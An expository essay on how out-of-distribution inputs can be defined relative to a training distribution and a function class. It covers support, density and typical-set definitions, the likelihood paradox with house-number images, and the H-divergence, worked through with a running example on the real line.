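# Defining out-of-distribution inputs relative to a training distribution and a function class

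## Samples, populations, points and function classes

In machine learning, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are inputs that differ from a model's training data. Researchers who study OOD generalization ask whether a model still gives correct answers on such inputs. Those who work on OOD detection build programs that flag them, so that the model can abstain or a person can take over. Both lines of work depend on the sense in which a new input can be "outside" the distribution of the training data.

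*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) defines "out of distribution" (OOD) for pairs of data-generating processes. Its example is a program that learns to translate English into French from a large collection of United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is an in-distribution problem because the process that produces them is indistinguishable from the one that produced the training set. Translating requests from ordinary users is an OOD problem because they may have different word frequencies, more colloquial phrasing and different sentence lengths. Some user will eventually type a sentence that also appears in a UN resolution, and under this definition the sentence by itself is neither in nor out of distribution.

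It is also unclear which differences from the training data should make an input out-of-distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a neural network trained to distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs, where the top-left pixel happened to be red in every training photo. Nobody seriously expects the network to misclassify a new photo just because that pixel is yellow. But two rules fit the training photos equally well. One always names the animal correctly, while the other does so when the pixel is red and swaps the two names when it is yellow. How much the yellow pixel matters depends on which rules the network could have learned and which of them the learning algorithm favours.

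### Population, sample and support

The population distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the training data come. The theory assumes that P exists, but nobody observes it directly. The learner has only the training sample S, a list of n examples. The theory usually also assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from P independently of the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, compare S to a window onto P and use papayas to illustrate how a sample can mislead. If 70% of the papayas on an island are tasty, someone who tastes five will still find all five bad about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024).

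The empirical distribution gives each of the n examples in S probability 1/n, so a classifier's error rate on the training sample equals its error rate under this distribution. The empirical distribution can still differ greatly from P. If P is a continuous distribution on a line, for example, a new draw from P will almost surely match none of the n examples. An input can therefore be absent from the training data without being outside P, and any finite-sample version of a definition has to account for this.

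When labels matter, the full distribution is a joint distribution over input-label pairs, and the distribution over inputs is one of its marginals. If a fixed rule determines the labels, it is enough to let P be the distribution over inputs and state the rule separately.

Q denotes an out-distribution, which is any distribution other than P from which test inputs may come. In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) build their framework on such a pair of distributions, one for training data and one for evaluation. They place no condition on how the two are related, and treat in-distribution learning as the special case in which the two distributions coincide. They add that the problem is solvable only if the distributions are related in some way, since unrelated training data would not help a learner on the test.

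Papers use "population" in different senses, which can reverse the meaning of a definition. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive regression models, defines the population as the domain over which one wants to learn a function. OOD problems arise when the sampling process gives the training data a different density. In one such case, the samples would eventually cover the whole domain, but with distorted frequencies. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) separates the training distribution from an "intended distribution", which covers what the classifier is likely to see in use. For example, the training photos may show birds on trees, while the intended distribution also includes birds on water or snow. If P refers only to the source of the training data, the first paper's population and the second paper's intended distribution are both examples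 of Q.

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability 1 under it. The support of a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is that interval, and the support of a normal distribution is the entire line, including the tails. OOD papers often define the support as the set of points with positive density, as *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) does. The two definitions can disagree at the edges. Changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability, so whether an endpoint has positive density depends partly on how the density is written. The closed-set definition avoids this problem. P and Q overlap when both give positive density or probability to a common region.

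### Function classes and VC dimension

A function class F is the set of functions a learner can choose from, for instance all networks of one architecture. For the papaya problem, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest the class of axis-aligned rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, where each function labels a papaya tasty exactly when it falls inside a particular rectangle. Choosing F before seeing the data restricts what the learner can conclude, and textbooks call this restriction an inductive bias. The problem is realizable if some function in F makes no error. F matters for OOD because an unusual feature of an input can affect a model's prediction only if some function in F depends on that feature. If every function in F ignored the top-left pixel, for example, turning that pixel yellow would not change any prediction.

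The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the standard measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no classifiers is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those points, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

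Thresholds on the line are the functions 1[x ≥ t], which equal 1 when x is at least t and 0 otherwise. A threshold can give a single point either label, but for two points a < b, no threshold gives 1 to a and 0 to b. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1 (Krishnamurthy, 2017, *Lecture 4*). It rises to 2 if the class also contains the reversed thresholds, which equal 1 below t. Intervals, which equal 1 between two endpoints and 0 elsewhere, also have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4.

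If F shatters a set of 2n points, knowing the labels of n of them does not rule out any labelling of the other n. Krishnamurthy states that a learner with n examples can therefore face a problem that some predictor solves perfectly but on which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A finite VC dimension rules this out once n is large enough. Aaronson and colleagues quote a version of this result in which F has VC dimension d and contains the true labelling. With a sample size of order (d/ε) log(1/(δε)), the probability is then at least 1 − δ that every function in F that fits all the training labels has error at most ε.

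The guarantee bounds only the error under P. A function can meet it for arbitrarily small ε and still be wrong at every point of a region with probability zero under P. If test inputs come from a distribution Q that favours this region, the theorem does not bound the function's error under Q.

### An example on the real line

A small example is enough to show how the main definitions of OOD differ. Inputs are real numbers, and P is uniform on the two intervals [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1]. Each interval has probability one half and density 1.25, and the gap between them has probability zero. The true label is 0 for x < 0.5 and 1 for x ≥ 0.5. F is the class of all thresholds 1[x ≥ t], with t any real number. The threshold at t = 0.5 gives the true label everywhere, so the problem is realizable. For instance, x could be a sensor reading with a pass mark of 0.5, where the process that supplied the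 training data never produces readings between 0.4 and 0.6.

Four test points recur:

| Input | Position | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | in the middle of the left interval | 0 |
| 0.4 | at the right edge of the left interval | 0 |
| 0.5 | in the gap, where the true label changes | 1 |
| 1.2 | beyond the right interval | 1 |

Different definitions of OOD classify these points differently.

### What a single input reveals about its source

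"Drawn from a different distribution" describes a relation between P and Q, or between two sampling processes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term in this sense, for a mismatch between training and deployment conditions. A deployed detector instead receives one input at a time and must accept or reject it before the next arrives.

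Many papers carry the phrase over unchanged from distributions to single inputs. *COMBOOD* (2026), which presents a detection method for image classifiers, defines its goal as a function g that equals 1 if the test image is drawn from the training distribution and 0 otherwise. No function can satisfy this definition literally once P and Q overlap. Suppose the number 0.3 is drawn twice in the example on the line, once from P and once from a Q that is uniform on [0, 0.4]. By the definition, g should return 1 the first time and 0 the second, but it must return the same value both times because it receives only the number, not the distribution it came from.

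One can still ask how probable each source is, but only for a specific Q. By Bayes' rule, an observation x multiplies the odds of Q against P by the ratio of their densities at x. At 0.3 the density of P is 1.25 and that of the uniform distribution on [0, 0.4] is 2.5, so even odds become two to one in favour of Q. If Q is instead uniform on [0.2, 1.2], with density 1, the same observation lowers even odds to 0.8 to one, and P becomes the likelier source. A run of inputs is far more informative. Twenty independent draws from P all land in [0, 0.4] about once in a million times, whereas draws from the first Q always do.

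A more careful formulation treats detection as a hypothesis test on a sample of size one. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the null hypothesis is that x comes from P, and the alternative is that x comes from some Q in a family of candidates that excludes P. The detector computes a score from x and rejects the null hypothesis if the score falls below a cutoff. This formulation is coherent because its probabilities describe how the rule behaves, and it doesn't depend on identifying where a particular input came from. The false-alarm rate, the probability that the rule flags an input from P, is well defined even when P and Q overlap. The probability that the rule flags an input from Q depends on which Q in the family the input comes from.

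In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) find no clear criterion in the literature for whether a single data point comes from the same distribution as the training set. Experimenters get round this by declaring the held-out test images "in" and some other collection "out". To illustrate the problem, the researchers take test images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos in ten categories, and raise their brightness step by step. One network's accuracy falls from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but nothing marks the step at which the images leave the distribution. As a less ambiguous alternative, they consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it drops below a user-chosen threshold. They note that the property then belongs to sets, varies from model to model, and has no meaning for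 a single image.

Abandoning point-level definitions altogether seems premature, since a monitor on a vehicle cannot wait for a batch of inputs. Single points can also be coherently classified if OOD is defined by where an input lies, regardless of what produced it. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) comes close to this when it defines OOD data as any sample not inside the "In-Distribution set". Identical inputs then always receive the same verdict, but the set is difficult to choose. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the tutorial counts foxes and houses as outside the set, along with any breeds missing from the training set. Whether a breed is missing depends on how finely dogs are divided, so the definition still leaves much open.

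### Four kinds of out-distribution

Even for whole distributions, where the phrase makes sense, "different from P" is a very weak condition. On the line, a Q that puts 51% of its probability on the left interval and 49% on the right differs from P, and so does a Q that is uniform on [5, 6]. Good performance on the first is almost no evidence of good performance on the second. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that researchers who use the term ambiguously may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They instead distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed-distributions, related-distributions, complement-distributions and synthetic-distributions. They also offer a template for stating which shifts a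 piece of work covers.

Each of the four names, read plainly, has an example on the line. Adding 0.2 to every draw from P produces a transformed distribution. A Q that keeps the two intervals but changes their proportions is related to P. The uniform distribution on the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 is in the complement of what P covers, and a list of numbers that a tester invents is synthetic. On this reading, the names describe how Q arises but do not determine where its points fall. Half the draws from the transformed distribution fall in the gap or above 1, where P produces no values, and the other half are values that P could also have produced.

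The reinforcement-learning taxonomy also notes that the label "OOD" alone does not specify whether an evaluation changes the starting states, the observations, the dynamics, the rewards or several of these at once. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lets the application determine the relevant distribution. For most tasks, it takes this to be the distribution of labels, so OOD means unseen classes. These details help someone who designs an experiment and chooses Q. But a deployed detector has no description of Q, only the input x and whatever its designers extracted from S. A definition meant to guide the detector must therefore draw the boundary from P alone, or from P and F together.

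## Definitions from the training distribution alone: support, density and typical set

The simplest definition that uses P alone counts an input as OOD when it lies outside the support of P. This definition requires no cut-off, and its false-alarm rate is zero because draws from P almost surely land inside the support. It is also very permissive. For example, the support of a normal distribution is the whole real line, so no number is OOD relative to it, not even one a hundred standard deviations from the mean.

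A density cut-off deals with such tails. If p is the density of P, an input x is OOD when p(x) ≤ λ, for some chosen number λ. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace the method to Christopher Bishop. A designer can choose λ so that the inputs with density above λ hold a set share of the probability, such as 95%. For the standard normal distribution, this flags every number more than 1.96 from zero. The percentage alone would not single out the tails without the density, because infinitely many sets have probability 95%. One of them is the whole line minus the interval between −0.063 and 0.063, and a detector built on it would flag the values where the density is highest.

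On the line from the previous section, with P uniform on [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], the two definitions almost coincide:

| Input | Outside the support? | Density | Density at or below λ = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 1.25 | no |
| 0.4 | no | 1.25 or 0, depending on how one writes the density at the edge | no or yes |
| 0.5 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 1.2 | yes | 0 | yes |

Any λ from 0 up to (but not including) 1.25 gives the same classifications. No cut-off keeps exactly 95% of the probability, because the density is flat and the inputs above any cut-off hold either all of the probability or none of it.

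### Relabelling the inputs reorders their densities

Density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume in higher dimensions, so it depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Suppose the inputs have density p, and a smooth invertible function f relabels each input x as f(x). In one dimension, the density at the relabelled point is p(x)/|f′(x)|, which is lower where f spreads points apart and higher where f squeezes them together. In higher dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures the local change in volume, replaces f′(x). Switching from millimetres to centimetres multiplies every density by the same factor and so preserves their order, but a nonlinear f can change which of two inputs has the higher density.

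Suppose a factory makes glass beads with diameters x between 0 and 1 millimetre, and the probability density at diameter x is 2x. One engineer records x, another records x², which is proportional to surface area, and a third records x³, which is proportional to volume.

| Recorded quantity | Density at the 0.2 mm bead | Density at the 0.8 mm bead | Beads that a 5% density cut-off flags |
|---|---|---|---|
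| x | 0.4 | 1.6 | diameters below 0.224 mm |
| x² | 1 | 1 | none, because the density is flat |
| x³ | 3.33 | 0.83 | diameters above 0.975 mm |

The beads are the same in every row, and all three engineers know the true density exactly. The first engineer would throw out the smallest beads, and the third would throw out the largest.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that relabelling the inputs can make almost any density p(x) equal a chosen score s(x) at each point. The result holds when p is positive everywhere on a convex set and s is continuous and stays above some positive number. In one dimension, the relabelling f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt has slope p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by this slope gives the new density, s(x). In many dimensions, relabelling a single coordinate this way is enough. If the score were 0.1 on a ball of ordinary inputs and 1 everywhere else, a density cut-off in the new coordinates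 would flag the ball.

Requiring the distribution to have a standard shape doesn't remove the freedom to change points' densities by relabelling. In two or more dimensions, a relabelling can swap any two points, and therefore their densities, while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, unchanged. The proof transforms the distribution into a uniform one, rotates a small region by an angle that depends on the distance from its centre, and then undoes the first transformation.

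A density cut-off can miss unusual inputs even when nobody has tampered with them. Le Lan and Dinh generate 15,625 pixels, of which about one in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the black pixels are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white pixels' region, so both have a density of about 10⁻³. The dark grey pixels have a density of 10⁻⁴, so a cut-off between the two values flags only them.

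### The invariance principle and the appeal to prior knowledge

None of these examples involves an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh argue that density cut-offs fail because they violate the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector's results should not change under any continuous invertible relabelling of the inputs. They reason that an input is only a representation of an object, just as a photo depends on the camera and lens as well as on what was photographed. Whether something is anomalous depends only on the object, and an invertible relabelling preserves all the information about it. A good representation may help a learner with limited data, but its influence should vanish when data and capacity are unlimited. This happens in classification, where the perfect classifier for relabelled inputs can undo the relabelling and apply the old rule.

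The comparison with classification seems to be the weak step. A classifier learns from class labels, which stay attached to the objects under any relabelling of the inputs, but an unsupervised detector has no class labels. In two or more dimensions, the swapping result then rules out far more than density cut-offs. An invariant detector that is given only P cannot flag one point and pass another if a relabelling can exchange them and leave P unchanged. In one dimension, some invariant rules remain possible, such as flagging the lowest and highest 2.5% of inputs. But that rule would pass 0.5 in the running example, since half of P lies on either side of it.

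One can therefore keep density cut-offs by arguing that the choice of coordinates isn't arbitrary. Someone who chooses to measure beads by diameter may know something about how beads become defective. Le Lan and Dinh accept this argument as long as people state that knowledge explicitly. One way is to specify a background distribution, with density q, that describes where anomalies come from, and then threshold the ratio p(x)/q(x). Changing coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. An ordinary density cut-off is the special case in which q is uniform in the chosen coordinates.

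Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that if OOD inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates, ranking inputs by p gives the highest possible AUROC. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one, and guessing scores 50%.) The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the ratio of the two densities is the best possible test statistic. In the factory, each engineer's cut-off is right for one kind of fault. A fault that makes all diameters equally likely has density 1, and its ratio to the training density 2x is largest for the smallest beads. A fault that makes all volumes equally likely has density 3x² over diameters, and its ratio to 2x is largest for the largest beads.

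Image experiments also show how much depends on the coordinates. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same kind of density model to the outputs of several pre-trained image encoders, with ImageNet photos as the training distribution. The average AUROC over four sets of OOD images was 93.2% with the DINOv2 encoder and 63.8% with MAE, so whether the detector was useful depended on the choice of representation. Encoding an image is not only a change of coordinates, however, because encoders discard information, and these two encoders also had different training data.

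Relabelling the inputs cannot make a zero density positive, because zero divided by any slope is still zero. On the line, 0.5 and 1.2 therefore remain outside the support however one measures the inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, raise this objection to Le Lan and Dinh, whose theorems assume a density that is positive everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh defend the assumption by arguing that even slight Gaussian noise makes every density positive. If the sensor in the running example had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the density at 0.5 would be about 2 × 10⁻²³. No realistic training set would contain such a reading, yet 0.5 would lie inside the support. The support definition is thus unaffected by relabelling, but it depends on a difference between zero and almost zero density that no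 one could detect from a sample.

### Typical sets

The most probable input can be atypical of a distribution, although both definitions so far treat the densest inputs as the safest. For example, if a loaded die shows a six 58% of the time and each other number 8.4% of the time, the most probable sequence of twenty rolls is twenty sixes, with a probability of about 1 in 54,000. Any particular sequence with exactly twelve sixes is about five million times less probable, but there are about 49 billion such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 18%. Someone who knew the die's bias would therefore still have reason to be suspicious of twenty sixes.

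The typical set makes this intuition precise by means of entropy. The entropy of P is h(P) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, the average of −log p(x) over draws from P, with a sum in place of the integral for discrete outcomes. A sequence x₁, …, xₙ is typical, for a chosen tolerance ε > 0, when

|−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ) − h(P)| ≤ ε.

The typical-set definition calls a single input x OOD when |−log p(x) − h(P)| > ε, so an input can be OOD because its density is too high or too low. The example die has an entropy of 1.36 nats per roll. Over twenty rolls, −log p averages 1.32 nats per roll for a run with twelve sixes and 0.54 for a run of all sixes. For long enough sequences, the typical set has a probability above 1 − ε.

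High-dimensional inputs can behave like long sequences of rolls. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples don't look like it. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared distance of a draw from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates that each average 1, so the distance is close to √d. A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072. The squared distance then averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78, so nearly all draws lie in a thin shell with a radius of about 55. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density in the shell, but the region near the centre has so little volume that draws almost never land there.

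Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, because its formula contains p. In polar coordinates, the density of a high-dimensional Gaussian as a function of distance from the centre peaks near √d, so even a plain density cut-off would flag the centre. When the density is flat, every point in the support has −log p(x) equal to the entropy, so it is typical for any ε. On the line, 0.2 is typical while 0.5 and 1.2 are not, which is the same result the support gives. Every run of twenty rolls of a fair die is equally probable, so twenty sixes are as typical as any other run.

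Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that the Gaussian shell reflects a choice to measure distance from the centre. If we instead measure the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every draw, the centre is perfectly typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies on the shell, at distance √d, but is highly atypical by this measure, because its average is 1 and the standard deviation of the average is only 0.018.

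### House numbers with high likelihood

Typicality entered the OOD literature as an explanation for a surprising result. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the CIFAR-10 photos. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns images into Gaussian noise and gives an exact density for each image. The researchers expected low densities for SVHN, a collection of house-number photos from Google Street View. They measured bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, the house numbers' likelihood was higher by about 3,300 bits per image, even though the training set contained no similar pictures.

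The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. For example, a model trained on photos of clothing gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits. The effect was one-directional, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. It also persisted across architectures. Ding and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gives a higher likelihood to house numbers.

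In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that the house numbers, like the all-grey image, have high density but lie outside the typical set. Glow never generates house numbers, which fits this account. Their test estimates the model's entropy by averaging −log p over the training images. It then averages −log p over a batch of M new images and measures how far the result is from the entropy estimate. They set the cut-off by repeatedly drawing batches of M from held-out images of the training type and measuring the same distance. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with false alarms on 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

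The test did much worse in other cases. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, it flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of the faces and of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value, so a test based on likelihood could not tell them apart.

### Typicality or estimation error

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation because it requires house numbers to lie within the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. They find it implausible that even infinitely many samples from that distribution would include a house number. They also prove that no detector can be perfect if the supports overlap. If the supports are disjoint, the true density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong.

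Zhang and colleagues also call the choice of typical set arbitrary. Among long strings of bits in which each bit is independently 1 with probability 75%, the all-ones string is the most probable but isn't typical. Suppose it replaces one typical string in the set, such as the one whose first 75% of bits are ones and the rest zeros. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, so small size and high probability give no reason to exclude the all-ones string. The typical set is distinctive because its members are nearly equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that property. This criticism of the definition seems right. The gambling house has good reason to suspect twenty sixes, but that reason comes from knowing how people cheat, and the house would also suspect twelve sixes followed by eight ones, which is a typical run.

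Estimation error can produce the anomaly even in a good model. Zhang and colleagues suppose that P is uniform over a million images and that an out-distribution Q is uniform over ten thousand others. Their hypothetical model is nearly perfect but shifts 1% of the probability from the first group to the second. Each image in the second group then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each image in the first has slightly less, 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The average log-likelihood on images from P changes only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. So a model can fit P extremely well, generate images from P 99% of the time, and still assign every OOD image a higher likelihood than every in-distribution one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smooth pictures such as house numbers may form a much smaller set than textured photos, in which case real models could fail in the same way.

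*Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (Laine and Tomlin, 2020) offers some evidence that fitted models leak probability like this. Laine and Tomlin sampled from a known mixture of 20 Gaussians in 100 dimensions and trained five models of the same form. The models used only about 12 of their 20 components, so they placed density in the empty space between the true clusters. Nearly all the true samples were typical under each model, but only about 40% of the models' own samples were typical under the true distribution. The setting is artificial, but a limited model class cannot explain the result. The experiment also shows that estimation error makes typicality tests less reliable, as it does density cut-offs.

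An identity that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem helps to locate the disagreement. Write M for the model's distribution and m for its density. Then

E_P[log m] − E_Q[log m] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + h(Q) − h(P),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions coincide. The left side should be positive if likelihood is to separate P from Q. It can be negative even for a model that fits P well, provided that Q has lower entropy than P, as smooth images plausibly do. But KL(Q‖M) is infinite if Q puts any probability where M has none, and then no reversal occurs. A reversal thus needs M to cover Q, either because P itself does or because the model leaks. Kim and Yoon found that adding a little Gaussian noise to the house numbers, which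 raises their entropy, brought the AUROC close to 1. This supports the role of entropy without settling which of the two reasons applies.

The success of the typicality test doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model mistakenly gives OOD images very high likelihoods, a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch the mistake. They concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint, and Le Lan and Dinh doubt that they are. Estimation error seems the more plausible explanation for house numbers, though not a proven one, because it requires a model to misplace only a tiny amount of probability, and models demonstrably misplace some.

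Researchers have since moved away from using likelihood alone. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, describe typicality as essentially a two-sided cut-off on likelihood and find that it retains some of likelihood's biases. They run a flow model backwards to turn an image into noise, then test whether the noise values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic checks the shape of the values' distribution, and another checks for correlations between them. The all-ones point would pass a test of distance from the centre but fail the check on shape. The method outperformed their likelihood and typicality baselines, but it still depends on the choice of coordinates, because Le Lan and Dinh's swap can exchange two points while keeping the noise Gaussian.

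### Better density models can be worse detectors

Li and colleagues argue that generative models would still have trouble detecting out-of-distribution inputs even if estimation were perfect. A generative model estimates only p(x), but deciding whether x came from elsewhere also requires its density under the out-distribution. In their example, P and the out-distribution Q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. The best normal model of P has mean 0. It gives −2 and 2 the same density, so they rank as equally suspicious, and the AUROC is about 86%. Moving the model's mean further and further left ruins the fit to P, but larger numbers then rank as more suspicious, which is correct for this Q, and the AUROC approaches 92%. An accurate density can therefore be the wrong score for a particular Q. The same shift would make the ranking much worse if Q had mean −2.

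They found the same conflict in image models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to ImageNet features, then degraded it in steps by replacing the estimated covariance with a trivial one. The likelihood of the training distribution got worse at each step, while detection of OOD images improved. Among flow models of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, better likelihoods did not consistently mean better detection of CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at detecting photos of plants and animals from another collection, but very bad at detecting pictures of textures.

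As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose modeling a coarser description of the input that keeps only the differences that matter. If a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that learns the frequency of each breed makes a typical dog look 100 times more anomalous than a typical cat. This is useless for detecting foxes or houses, and a model of the two species would work better. The breed model is the right one if the goal is to find rare breeds. P is the same in both cases, so P alone can't determine whether to model breeds or species.

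## Defining out-of-distribution by whether a class of classifiers can tell the data apart

Choosing between a model of breeds and a model of species means choosing which differences between inputs matter. One way to make this choice explicit is to specify a class G of detectors, where each detector g either flags an input (g(x) = 1) or passes it (g(x) = 0). A difference between two inputs then matters only if some detector in G flags one and passes the other.

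Under the separation definition, a distribution Q is OOD relative to P and G if some g in G often flags samples from Q but rarely flags samples from P. With tolerances α and β, this means that some g in G satisfies P(g = 1) ≤ α and Q(g = 1) ≥ 1 − β. G need not be the class F that the model came from, although the two are often related.

On the line, let G contain thresholds in both directions, so that a detector flags either everything at or above some t or everything at or below it. If Q is uniform on [1.1, 1.3], the threshold at 1.1 flags all of Q and none of P, so Q is OOD for any tolerances. If Q is uniform on the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, any threshold that flags part of Q also flags at least half of P. A class that includes intervals can flag all of Q and none of P by using the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

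### The H-divergence

A single number often replaces the two tolerances. The H-divergence between P and Q is

d_G(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(g = 1) − Q(g = 1)|,

where the supremum, the smallest upper bound, ranges over all g in G. The divergence runs from 0, when every detector flags P and Q equally often, to 2, when some detector in G separates them perfectly or comes arbitrarily close.

The measure comes from *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004), which presents an algorithm for detecting changes in the process behind a series of measurements, such as the strengths of metal beams leaving a factory. The algorithm compares a fixed window of older readings with a sliding window of the newest ones. The user chooses a family of sets, and the distance is twice the largest change in the probability of any set in the family. For environmental readings spread over a region,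 the sets might be circles or rectangles on the map. The set whose probability changed most also shows where to look for the change.

Kifer and colleagues restricted the family of sets because total variation distance, which uses every measurable set, is too sensitive for practical purposes. Their example is two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. If Q is P with those numbers removed and the rest scaled up to compensate, the total variation distance is 0.2, twice the probability of the missing numbers, which was 0.1. The threshold divergence between P and Q is about one billionth.

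Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, applied the idea to classifiers trained in one setting and used in another, such as a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user. They replaced the family of sets with a class of classifiers H, which gives the H-divergence its name. They too found total variation overly strict, since a classifier from a limited class can make errors only on certain sets. A finite sample is also enough to estimate the divergence when H has finite VC dimension.

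Ben-David and colleagues also relate the divergence to classification error. Suppose that G contains the opposite, 1 − g, of each detector g, and that a mixture contains equal numbers of draws from P and Q. If the best detector in G sorts the mixture with error rate e, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). An error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives a divergence of 0, and an error rate of 12.5% gives 1.5.

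However, finding the best detector can be very hard. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for halfspaces (sets of points on one side of a flat boundary). In practice, people train one detector and accept its result as an approximation. If that detector fails to separate P from Q, G may still contain a better one.

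### From constant functions to all functions

Enlarging G never lowers the divergence. If G contains just the two constant functions, one flagging everything and the other nothing, the divergence between any two distributions is zero. If G contains all measurable functions, the divergence equals total variation distance, defined here with a factor of 2. Many texts drop that factor, as Aaronson and colleagues do, so that the maximum is 1. If G contains only threshold functions, the divergence is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions.

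| Q | Thresholds | Intervals | All measurable functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P without numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 | 0.0000000014 | 0.0000000025 | 0.2 |
| uniform on [0, 1] | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| uniform on [0, 0.4] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| uniform on the gap | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| uniform on [1.1, 1.3] | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The divergence is a difference between two probabilities, so it captures "often" and "rarely" only loosely. Suppose one Q draws from P 90% of the time and from the gap 10% of the time, while a second Q keeps P's two intervals but gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%. Both have an interval divergence of 0.2 from P, but only the first produces inputs that P never produces.

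Kifer and colleagues discuss the same contrast and propose dividing the difference by the square root of either the set's average probability under P and Q or one minus that average, whichever is smaller. This gives 0.45 for the Q that puts some probability in the gap and 0.15 for the Q that changes the proportions.

The ε-weight ratio used by Aaronson and colleagues separates the two cases more sharply. It is the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with probability at least ε under Q. With ε = 0.05, it is zero for the Q that puts probability in the gap and 0.83 for the other. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a weight ratio relative to a chosen collection of sets, which could be the sets that detectors in G flag. If that ratio is bounded away from zero and the labelling rule doesn't change, a learner should be able to adapt from P to Q.

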